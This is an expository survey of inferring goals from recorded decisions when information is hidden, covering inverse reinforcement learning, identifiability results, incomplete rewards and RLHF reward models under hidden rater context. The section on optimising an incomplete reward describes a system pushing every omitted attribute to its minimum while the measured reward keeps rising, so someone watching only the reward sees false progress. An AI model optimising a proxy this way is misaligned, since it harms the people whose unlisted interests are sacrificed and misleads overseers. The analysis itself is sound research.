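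## Inferring goals from decisions made on unseen information

The assistants in those games share the person's goals from the start. A real system has to learn them, and it can do so by working backwards from what an expert did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward (a numerical score) that would make the expert's recorded actions near-optimal. A system with the right reward can plan in new situations, whereas a clone can only repeat what experts do in familiar ones. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. It used Google Maps data on 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery, and recommendations based on the inferred reward improved route quality by 16–24%.

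Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, write the inference using Bayes' rule. If D is a record of situations sₜ and actions aₜ, the probability of a reward R is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π π_R(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_R(a | s) is the probability that someone with reward R would take action a in situation s. A common choice for this is the *softmax* formula:

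π_R(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / τ), summed over all actions a′

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a. When τ is small, they almost always take the best action, and when it is large, they choose nearly at random.

In both formulas, s stands for both what the expert saw and what the record contains. If the expert saw a recorded part x and an unrecorded cue u, the correct factor is π_R(aₜ | xₜ, uₜ), which the system can't calculate. Standard IRL uses π_R(aₜ | xₜ) instead, so any choice the expert made because of u looks like a mistake or a whim.

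### Two readings of the same choices

In the two-treatment example of Benac and colleagues, doctors give Treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, which the record omits, and Treatment B to the rest. B is three times as common as A, so the softmax formula gives

Q(B) − Q(A) = τ × ln 3 ≈ 1.1τ

Standard IRL therefore infers that B is best for everyone and that doctors make mistakes, instead of inferring that they are always right.

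A system acting on the first reading would give everyone B or flag a quarter of the doctors' decisions as errors. A system acting on the second would leave the choice to the doctors until the hospital started recording blood pressure.

| Correct decisions | Doctors go by blood pressure | B is best for all, and doctors err |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone B | 75% | 100% |
| Leave the choice to the doctors | 100% | 75% |

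Acting on the wrong reading loses 25 percentage points in either case. Suppose the system has to choose without the doctors and without knowing the patient's blood pressure. B is the better choice under both readings if the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, but not necessarily otherwise. If giving B to a patient with low pressure is four times as bad as giving A to a patient with high pressure, giving everyone B causes an average harm of 0.25 × 4 = 1 per patient, while giving everyone A causes 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so A is the better choice. The doctors' choices would not change, because the 25% figure depends on how common low blood pressure is, not on how harmful the mistakes are.

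The inferred reward also transfers badly. In a hospital where 60% of patients have low blood pressure, a system using this reward would still recommend B for everyone, which would be right for only 40%.

### Why behaviour does not determine goals

The example is one case of a general argument:

1. What people do depends on their goals, and also on their beliefs, their information and their skill.
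2. The record contains what they did, but not these causes.
3. Different combinations of the causes can produce the same actions.
4. The record therefore doesn't determine their goals.

Rane and colleagues illustrate the role of beliefs with Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery in a courtyard, which she can reach only by going through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that she does too, will infer that she prefers fast food.

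Rane and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes with two goals. In the hardest scenario, the simulated walker didn't know about the shortcuts and reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes. Standard inverse reinforcement learning confidently inferred the wrong preference. A version that also considered whether the walker knew about the shortcuts inferred the right one, and 100 human participants who watched the same routes reasoned in much the same way. But the researchers had given this version a list of just two possible beliefs to consider, and nobody has such a list for everything a doctor might notice.

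Premise 2 has exceptions, since some experts write down some of their reasons, as the college advisors did.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a strong version of premise 3. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. If p is the planner and R the reward, the person's policy is π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Each of these pairs, for example, fits a group of doctors perfectly:

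| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses well, with a few human biases | Patients recover |
| Does what these doctors do, whatever the reward | Nothing matters |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever these doctors do, 0 for anything else |
| Makes the choices that a good planner would make for the opposite reward | Patients do not recover |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer sees everything the person sees and knows the person's policy exactly, so more data can't help. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

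Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this doesn't help when they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. The second and third pairs in the table require little more than a description of the policy itself. The first requires details of human biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The fourth is almost exactly as long as the first because it only adds two minus signs.

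The result about the opposite reward is firmer than the claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the second claim and support it with informal arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they have no precise definition of a reasonable language. Still, an observer who can't rule out the opposite of someone's goals clearly needs something besides simplicity to identify those goals.

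Inferring goals from decisions is even harder when the record omits a cue that the decision-maker saw. Even if we assume that doctors always choose the best action for their goals, we could attribute almost any reward to them and explain each departure from it by something they noticed that wasn't recorded. Benac and colleagues point out that a hidden variable that encodes the whole list of actions makes any record look optimal. Assuming that experts are rational therefore rules out very little unless we also limit what they might have seen.

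### How much an assumption of expertise settles

One could reply that nobody seriously believes doctors are trying to harm their patients, and that a modest assumption about their competence would rule out such absurd possibilities. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) take this view in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. They agree that nothing useful can be inferred from behaviour without some assumption about what rational behaviour looks like, but they argue that this assumption can be much weaker than perfect rationality. An analyst can fix some parts of the model and estimate others, such as how biased a clinician's beliefs are. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that minimal assumptions will be enough. They observe that people routinely judge one another's goals and often agree, which means they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

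This reply only partly resolves the two-treatment example. If we assume only that doctors choose the better treatment more than half the time, we can rule out that A is best for everyone, because doctors would then be right only 25% of the time. We can also rule out the opposite of the doctors' real goals. But we can't rule out either of the original readings, in which the doctors are right 75% and 100% of the time.

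A stronger assumption does separate them. If doctors choose the best treatment at least 90% of the time, they make mistakes with at most 10% of patients. They give A to 25%, so A must be best for between 15% and 35%, and B can't be best for everyone. We therefore learn something about what the doctors are trying to do, but not which patients need A.

However, the 90% figure has to come from a source other than the record. People who know the profession may be able to defend such a figure, but they could also be wrong. For example, an analyst who had assumed that the bail judges were experts would have explained their errors as responses to hidden cues.

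Behaviour in a second setting can sometimes replace part of the assumption. Suppose another hospital has similar doctors, and a survey shows that half of its patients have low blood pressure. Doctors who respond to blood pressure would give A to 50% of patients there, while doctors who err at random would still give it to about 25%. The analyst needs only the overall rate of low blood pressure, not each patient's reading. Rawat and Rust cite a related proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can reveal a reward up to a constant. However, that proof requires a known planner, and comparing hospitals requires the analyst to already suspect that blood pressure matters.

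A modest assumption about expertise is therefore enough to rule out perverse goals. Inferring what experts want in enough detail to act on it also requires an assumption about what the experts could see.

### The smallest perturbation that makes experts look right

Benac and colleagues measure how much information must be missing if the experts were near-optimal. They give each episode n, such as one patient's hospital stay, its own adjustment zₙ to the reward, then look for the adjustments with the smallest total size, Σ‖zₙ‖, that make the recorded actions close to optimal. If every adjustment is zero, this is standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

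The size of an adjustment is meaningful only if adjustments affect the reward in a fixed way. If the reward contained a term φ × zₙ and the algorithm could choose φ freely, it could make zₙ arbitrarily small by making φ larger. Benac and colleagues avoid this by placing overlapping zones, called *kernels*, across the range of recorded situations. The adjustment for an episode specifies how much reward each action gains or loses near the centre of each zone. The algorithm counts each adjustment once per episode, so a single cue that affects ten decisions doesn't count ten times.

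Training has two phases:

1. The algorithm runs standard IRL with all adjustments at zero. This produces one shared reward that explains as much of the behaviour as the record allows.
2. The algorithm freezes the shared reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty keeps the model's estimates without adjustments close to those of the first phase, so that any improvement has to come from the adjustments.

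In the two-treatment example with τ = 1, the first phase puts B ahead of A by 1.10. If the second phase must make each doctor's actual choice 95% likely, that choice needs a lead of ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The required adjustment is then 1.85 for patients who received B and 4.04 for those who received A, which averages 0.75 × 1.85 + 0.25 × 4.04 ≈ 2.4. The average would be the same if the doctors had chosen at random, with a 75% chance of B, so it can't be used to judge whether to trust them.

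Three simulated navigation tasks show that longer episodes contain more evidence. At each fork, the expert turns left or right according to a hidden fact, but the record contains only the expert's positions. The first task has one fork. The other two have two forks each, with both turns depending on the same hidden fact in one task and on separate facts in the other.

Benac and colleagues also ran two tests in which they hid some of the recorded variables to see whether the measured gap would grow. One used a simulator of brain tumour treatment with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The other used real data from 1,684 intensive care stays of patients with low blood pressure, in which clinicians could give a vasopressor, fluids, both or neither.

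| Test | Actions matched by standard IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one fork | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two forks, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two forks, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour, one variable hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour, two variables hidden | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
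| Tumour, only time visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, only time visible | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures count only decisions at the forks. The average adjustment for one hidden fact is about the same whether it controls one fork or two, but it is more than twice as large for two separate facts. An expert who turned at random at each fork would produce the same kinds of routes as an expert following two separate facts. Consistent choices within an episode are therefore some evidence of a cue, although a lasting habit could also produce them.

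In the intensive care data, adding variables that predict little hardly changed the measure, while adding all the recorded variables more than halved it. This is good evidence that the measure responds to relevant information, not just to the number of variables. The rise in matched actions from 63% to 89% is weaker evidence that something was missing. A stay has about 60 recorded steps on average, and the method fits up to 120 numbers to it (30 zones and four actions), using the same actions it is then tested on. The penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but they could still fit a good deal of random variation.

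The remaining 5.63 can't be split into causes. It may include bedside impressions, but also errors and differences between doctors. Because Benac and colleagues assume one reward for everyone, a difference in two doctors' aims would look like missing information. The sizes also can't be compared between tests, because the episodes and rewards differ.

The method measures missing information but doesn't recover it, since many different cues could require the same adjustment. In the navigation tasks, the adjustments fell into two, two and four groups, matching the hidden facts. In a hospital, similar groups might show that clinicians treated two sets of patients differently at the same blood pressure, but not whether the clinicians were responding to the colour of a patient's skin or to a family's wishes. A system also can't use the adjustments to treat a new patient, because the algorithm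 calculates them from what clinicians did during the patient's whole stay. The shared reward is still the one standard IRL found in the first phase, so in the two-treatment example it favours B for everyone.

The method's adjustments can show where better records would help. When only time was visible in the tumour simulator, standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed mostly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments were near those months. A hospital could use similar results to decide when to ask doctors for their reasons.

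### Observation models, causal diagrams and random shocks

Other methods avoid some of this ambiguity by assuming more about what the expert saw. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, start from an *observation model*, which gives the probability of each observation in each true state of the world. Suppose the hospital records pulse but not blood pressure, and knows that 80% of patients with low pressure have a fast pulse, compared with 20% of the others. The probability that a patient with a fast pulse has low pressure is then

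(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 57%

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should give A to patients with a fast pulse and B to the rest. It would then be right for 80% of patients, compared with 75% if it gave everyone B. To build the observation model, the hospital would have to measure pulse and blood pressure together in a sample of patients, so someone must already know which cue is missing.

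Djeumou and colleagues point out that even a system with the correct reward may not behave like the expert, because it still has less information than the expert does. They reduce this difference by adding rules about the task, such as requiring a vehicle to reach its target and return without leaving the road. In their simulations, these rules improved the learned policies, especially when there were few demonstrations.

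*Causal IRL*, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires a causal diagram and some knowledge of the reward's form. As Bareinboim and colleagues describe it, the method first finds a small set of recorded inputs that passes the test for safe imitation, then runs a standard IRL algorithm on them. The resulting policies can outperform the expert because they use the extra knowledge about the reward, while causal cloning only matches the expert's performance. The method is meant to produce good decisions, not to discover what the expert wanted. In the two-treatment example, no set of recorded inputs passes the test, so the method guarantees no more than direct copying does.

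Economists have long assumed that the people they study observe things economists don't. In the approach that Rawat and Rust survey, a person's reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock that the person observes and the economist doesn't. The person always picks the best action, and their choices look random only because the shocks are missing from the data. If the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax formula above, with τ as the scale of the shocks.

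The same formula can thus describe people who make mistakes and people who respond to something unrecorded. The two interpretations lead to opposite advice. Suppose A has an average reward of 0 and B of 1.10, with τ = 1, so that doctors choose B 75% of the time. If their choices of A are errors, their average reward is 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.82. If they choose the better option after seeing the shocks, their average reward is ln(e⁰ + e^1.10) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

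| Average reward | Doctors' own choices | B for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of A are errors | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Choices of A respond to unrecorded facts | 1.39 | 1.10 |

The model fits the record equally well in both rows, but a hospital should overrule its doctors only in the first.

The usual version also assumes that the shocks are new at each decision and affect the future only through the action. A patient's frailty breaks both assumptions, because it lasts for the whole stay and directly affects the patient's outcome. Rawat and Rust call these assumptions restrictive and explain that they mainly make the calculations easier. Simulation-based methods can relax them but require more computation.

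Even with these assumptions, the choices reveal only differences in value between actions. The AI Clinician, for instance, used 750 states and 25 actions, so its reward could have 750 × 25 = 18,750 unknown values. The clinicians' choice probabilities contain only 750 × 24 = 18,000 independent numbers. Economists often supply the missing values, 750 in this case, by choosing an *anchor action* whose reward they claim to know in every state. For people who read a serial story in paid instalments, the anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of zero. It is much harder to assign a reward to giving no treatment in intensive care, since this could mean recovery in one patient and neglect in another. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor's reward is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but predict the wrong behaviour when conditions change.

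### Optimising an incomplete reward

A reward inferred from charts can depend only on what the charts contain. If doctors also cared about patients' comfort and nobody recorded it, comfort will be missing from the reward. This differs from a missing blood pressure reading because comfort is part of the doctors' goal, not just a fact they use to reach it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that specifying a reward perfectly is routinely impossible, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. People who write contracts sometimes leave gaps on purpose and expect a court with better information to fill them later.

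*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system optimises an incomplete reward without such corrections. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the reward includes only a smaller number, J, of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but increasing each one uses up a limited resource. The system keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as it can be.

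If this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute provably ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little more, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher. This happens even if the system isn't hostile to comfort or anything else.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

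| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete reward can help at first because revenue and engagement start so low. If the system continues past the best state, utility falls below its starting level while the reward keeps rising, so someone who monitored only the reward would see steady progress.

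Low values of the omitted attributes aren't always bad for the person overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, under two main conditions:

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be *compact*, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
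- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The first condition fails if the trade-off stays favourable forever. Suppose utility is 2a + b, the resource limit is a + b ≤ 10, and the reward includes only a. Moving from a = b = 5 to a = 110 and b = −100 raises utility from 15 to 120, so neglecting b does no harm. The condition holds if, for example, each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last, relative to the resources it uses, as in the recommendation example. The second condition explains why the loss in that example is limited. Diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so utility stops falling at 14.1.

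The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resource. In a hospital, treating an infection may improve both blood pressure and comfort, and leaving comfort out of the reward then does no harm. The two goals conflict once the system has used up the options that improve both and can raise its score only by, for example, giving more of a drug with unpleasant side effects. The theorem does not establish how soon that happens.

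Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to leave every attribute that the reward omits unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain for the person. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the system has to protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep updating the reward. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and the reward always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. In the recommendation example, the reward has to cover revenue and engagement at first, but once all four attributes reach 5, the person has to stop the system or change the reward. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. All of this requires the person to be able to see the attributes that the reward omits, and the system to change things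 slowly enough for the person to respond.

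## Learning values from comparisons with hidden context

Chatbot developers mostly learn what people want by asking them, not by inferring goals from their actions. Raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. But raters' choices can depend on information the reward model never receives, just as a doctor's referral can depend on things missing from the chart.

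Developers usually turn choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of two answers,

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If there are only two answers and 80% of choices favour *a*, its score settles ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 above that of *b*. The result is the same whether every rater picks *a* 80% of the time or 80% of raters always pick it.

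### What raters respond to

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as any information that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context has several sources, which need different remedies.

| Source | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A fact only the rater knew | The clinic that one answer recommends has closed | Giving the model the fact |
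| Differences between raters | One wants a short answer, another a detailed one | Knowing whose preference it is |
| Mixed instructions | Some raters judge helpfulness, others harmlessness | Recording the instructions |
| Error | A rater clicks on the wrong answer | Collecting more choices |

Collecting more choices from raters helps only if their errors are random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in raters' state during the work distort their choices systematically. If all the raters tire and start to favour short answers, more data collected the same way will contain the same bias.

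### Why the fitted scores work like votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model with hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof starts from a condition that holds for every answer a when the fit is as good as possible:

Σ σ(u(a) − u(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over all other answers c

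Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and p(a, c) is the share of choices that favour a over c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. If the prediction were too low, raising a's score would improve the fit. Now suppose that a really wins more often than b but has no higher score. The model would then predict no more wins for a than for b, which contradicts the condition. So the answer with more wins must have the higher score. (The full proof also covers a small penalty on large scores.)

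The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the theorem describes the limiting case of unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. It asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they want to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the answers have these values, and students always choose the one worth more to them:

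| | Low-income students (20%) | High-income students (80%) | Average utility | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid information | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Other content | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |

Aid information has higher average utility, but the reward model scores the other content 1.39 higher, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention aid less.

A choice shows which answer a student prefers but not how strongly. If the aid information were worth only 3 to low-income students, its average utility would be 0.6, lower than that of the other content, but each student would still make the same choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, however much there is.

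Noisy choices reveal a little about how strong preferences are. If each student follows the Bradley-Terry formula, high-income students, who only slightly prefer the other answer, choose aid information 27% of the time, and low-income students almost always choose it. Aid information then wins 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 41.5% of comparisons, which is closer to half but still a loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that this kind of noise limits the ratio of the best answer's average utility to the Borda winner's, which has no limit without noise. With utilities as far apart as these, the ratio can be at most about 25, and here it is 2.5.

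The company could ask students to rate each answer from 0 to 10 and fit the ratings by ordinary regression, which recovers the average. But this works only if a 10 means the same to everyone, and it gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Knowing each student's income would help more than either way of averaging, because the chatbot could then give each group what it wants, for an average utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

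Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted model still ranks answers by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to each answer's value. Ordinary mistakes may roughly meet this condition, but a student's income doesn't, because it affects the value of one answer much more than the other.

### How a third answer can change the winner

Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case in which the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair, but the fitted model still ranks the options in the wrong order.

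| Answer | Value to raters | Average utility | Average share of wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Answer a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%, and b beats c by 90% to 10%. Borda count ranks b first because its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for a. The same 10% of raters who value b at 1 value a at 0. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like a best pretended to prefer c to b, b's average would fall to 35% and a would win.

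The ranking of a and b therefore depends on whether the developer included c in the dataset. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examined 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using estimates of how much different groups valued each option. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking, and for 136 it changed the top option. This effect persists even with unlimited comparisons.

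### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional preference learning* (DPL) predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In its simpler form, the model gives each answer a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and predicts

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An answer that some raters love and others hate will lose to weak answers surprisingly often and beat strong ones surprisingly often. A wide curve fits that pattern better than any single score. Another version, the categorical one, assigns probabilities to ten possible scores.

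To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation that the visible text explains:

r² = variance of μ across answers / (variance of μ across answers + average of s²)

A low r² suggests that hidden context matters. The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. The prompts indicated which instruction the raters had been given, because those judging harm had mostly seen prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction.

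| Training data | r², bell curves | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without the instructions | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The measure fell in both versions when the instructions were mixed. But a value of 0.53 corresponds to a single instruction in one column and mixed instructions in the other, so no fixed value signals a problem.

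Comparisons don't fully determine r² either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change any predictions. But it changes how much scores vary across the dataset, and therefore r².

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to make reward models safer. They collected 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. A cautious version of each model ranked answers by the score at the bottom 1% of the predicted range.

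| Model trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curves, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curves, bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution helps because a harmful answer that follows the user's request scores well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness, so its scores vary widely. The improvement from 25.1% to 20.3% amounts to only nine pairs, though, so the 13.4% result is more convincing.

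The same caution would be a mistake in the college-aid example. Aid information has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while the other content has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. On a bell curve, the bottom 1% lies about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is −7.3 for aid information and −0.1 for the other content. A cautious company comparing these two values would drop the aid information even if it knew the true averages. A wide spread can mean that an answer is dangerous or that a minority badly needs it, and the developer has to find out which.

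### Missing facts and different values

Disagreement in real data is harder to detect than disagreement created by deliberately mixing two instructions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Among the disagreements the researchers examined, length played a part in 38% in the first dataset and 44% in the second, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

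Zhang and colleagues then tested how well reward models identify disputed pairs. They measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The original bell-curve method scored 0.549 and 0.573, and it predicted raters' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model. Versions trained on richer labels, such as ties and the strength of each preference, scored between 0.58 and 0.65. These methods find some disagreement but miss a lot of it.

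Even a perfect measure of disagreement would not explain it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers reveal only the overall balance of opinion. Suppose raters split evenly on a pair of answers. At least four situations would produce that split:

| Reason for the split | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with herself when asked again | Raters who choose "no preference" if they can |
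|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half know a fact that the rest don't | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Half have different values | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Asking the same rater twice reveals lasting disagreement, which equals twice the gap between the first two columns of figures. Offering a "no preference" option reveals indifference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that using both methods identifies both quantities, and confirm this on simulated data. But the last two rows remain identical even with both methods. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that lasting disagreement may reflect different values, or only a different standard or reading of the task.

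The difference matters because a chatbot should correct for a missing fact in its answers to everyone, but might reasonably answer people with different values differently. One way to distinguish the two cases is to give every rater the fact and ask again. If the clinic has closed, raters who learn this will probably stop preferring the answer that recommends it, while raters who want shorter answers will not change their minds. But someone first has to find out which fact is missing, and the raters' choices don't show that.

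### Supplying the context

Recent methods add information about the rater, the instruction or the answer.

Shirali and colleagues show that linking even two choices by the same anonymous person helps, because it reveals how much preferences vary between people. If every type of person has judged every pair, a developer who trains only on the pairs where all types agree can recover the ranking by average utility. In a test with three simulated types, who wanted long, short and medium-length text, this raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. This method discards every pair on which people disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them uses those pairs too, but takes more computation.

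*AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about allocating humanitarian aid, instead weights several sets of values according to recorded characteristics of the raters. Its test population is synthetic. Any characteristic that nobody recorded is still hidden context.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two coarse quality labels for each answer to determine the means and standard deviations in the bell-curve model. Comparisons alone can't determine them, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Suppose an answer has an 84% chance of being worth more than 0 and a 16% chance of being worth more than 2. Those thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. The method beat the alternatives on four datasets with divided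 raters. However, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, which may also have averaged over hidden context.

Telling a reward model the context is not enough if each context always appears with the same type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A model trained on their choices has little evidence of what a layperson would want if they asked the same question. To test this, they used the helpfulness and harmlessness data and told the reward model which instruction applied. When each instruction had appeared with only one type of prompt in training, all three designs they tried had accuracy below 55% on the opposite combinations. Accuracy rose as more of these combinations were included in training, so they recommend assigning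 prompts to raters at random where possible.

They also suggest asking raters for their reasons, which could reveal a missing fact as well as a difference in aims. But when a prompt is ambiguous, the missing fact is what the user meant, which raters can only guess. The chatbot could ask the user, though current evaluation methods may discourage this. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade responses to ambiguous prompts, responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48.
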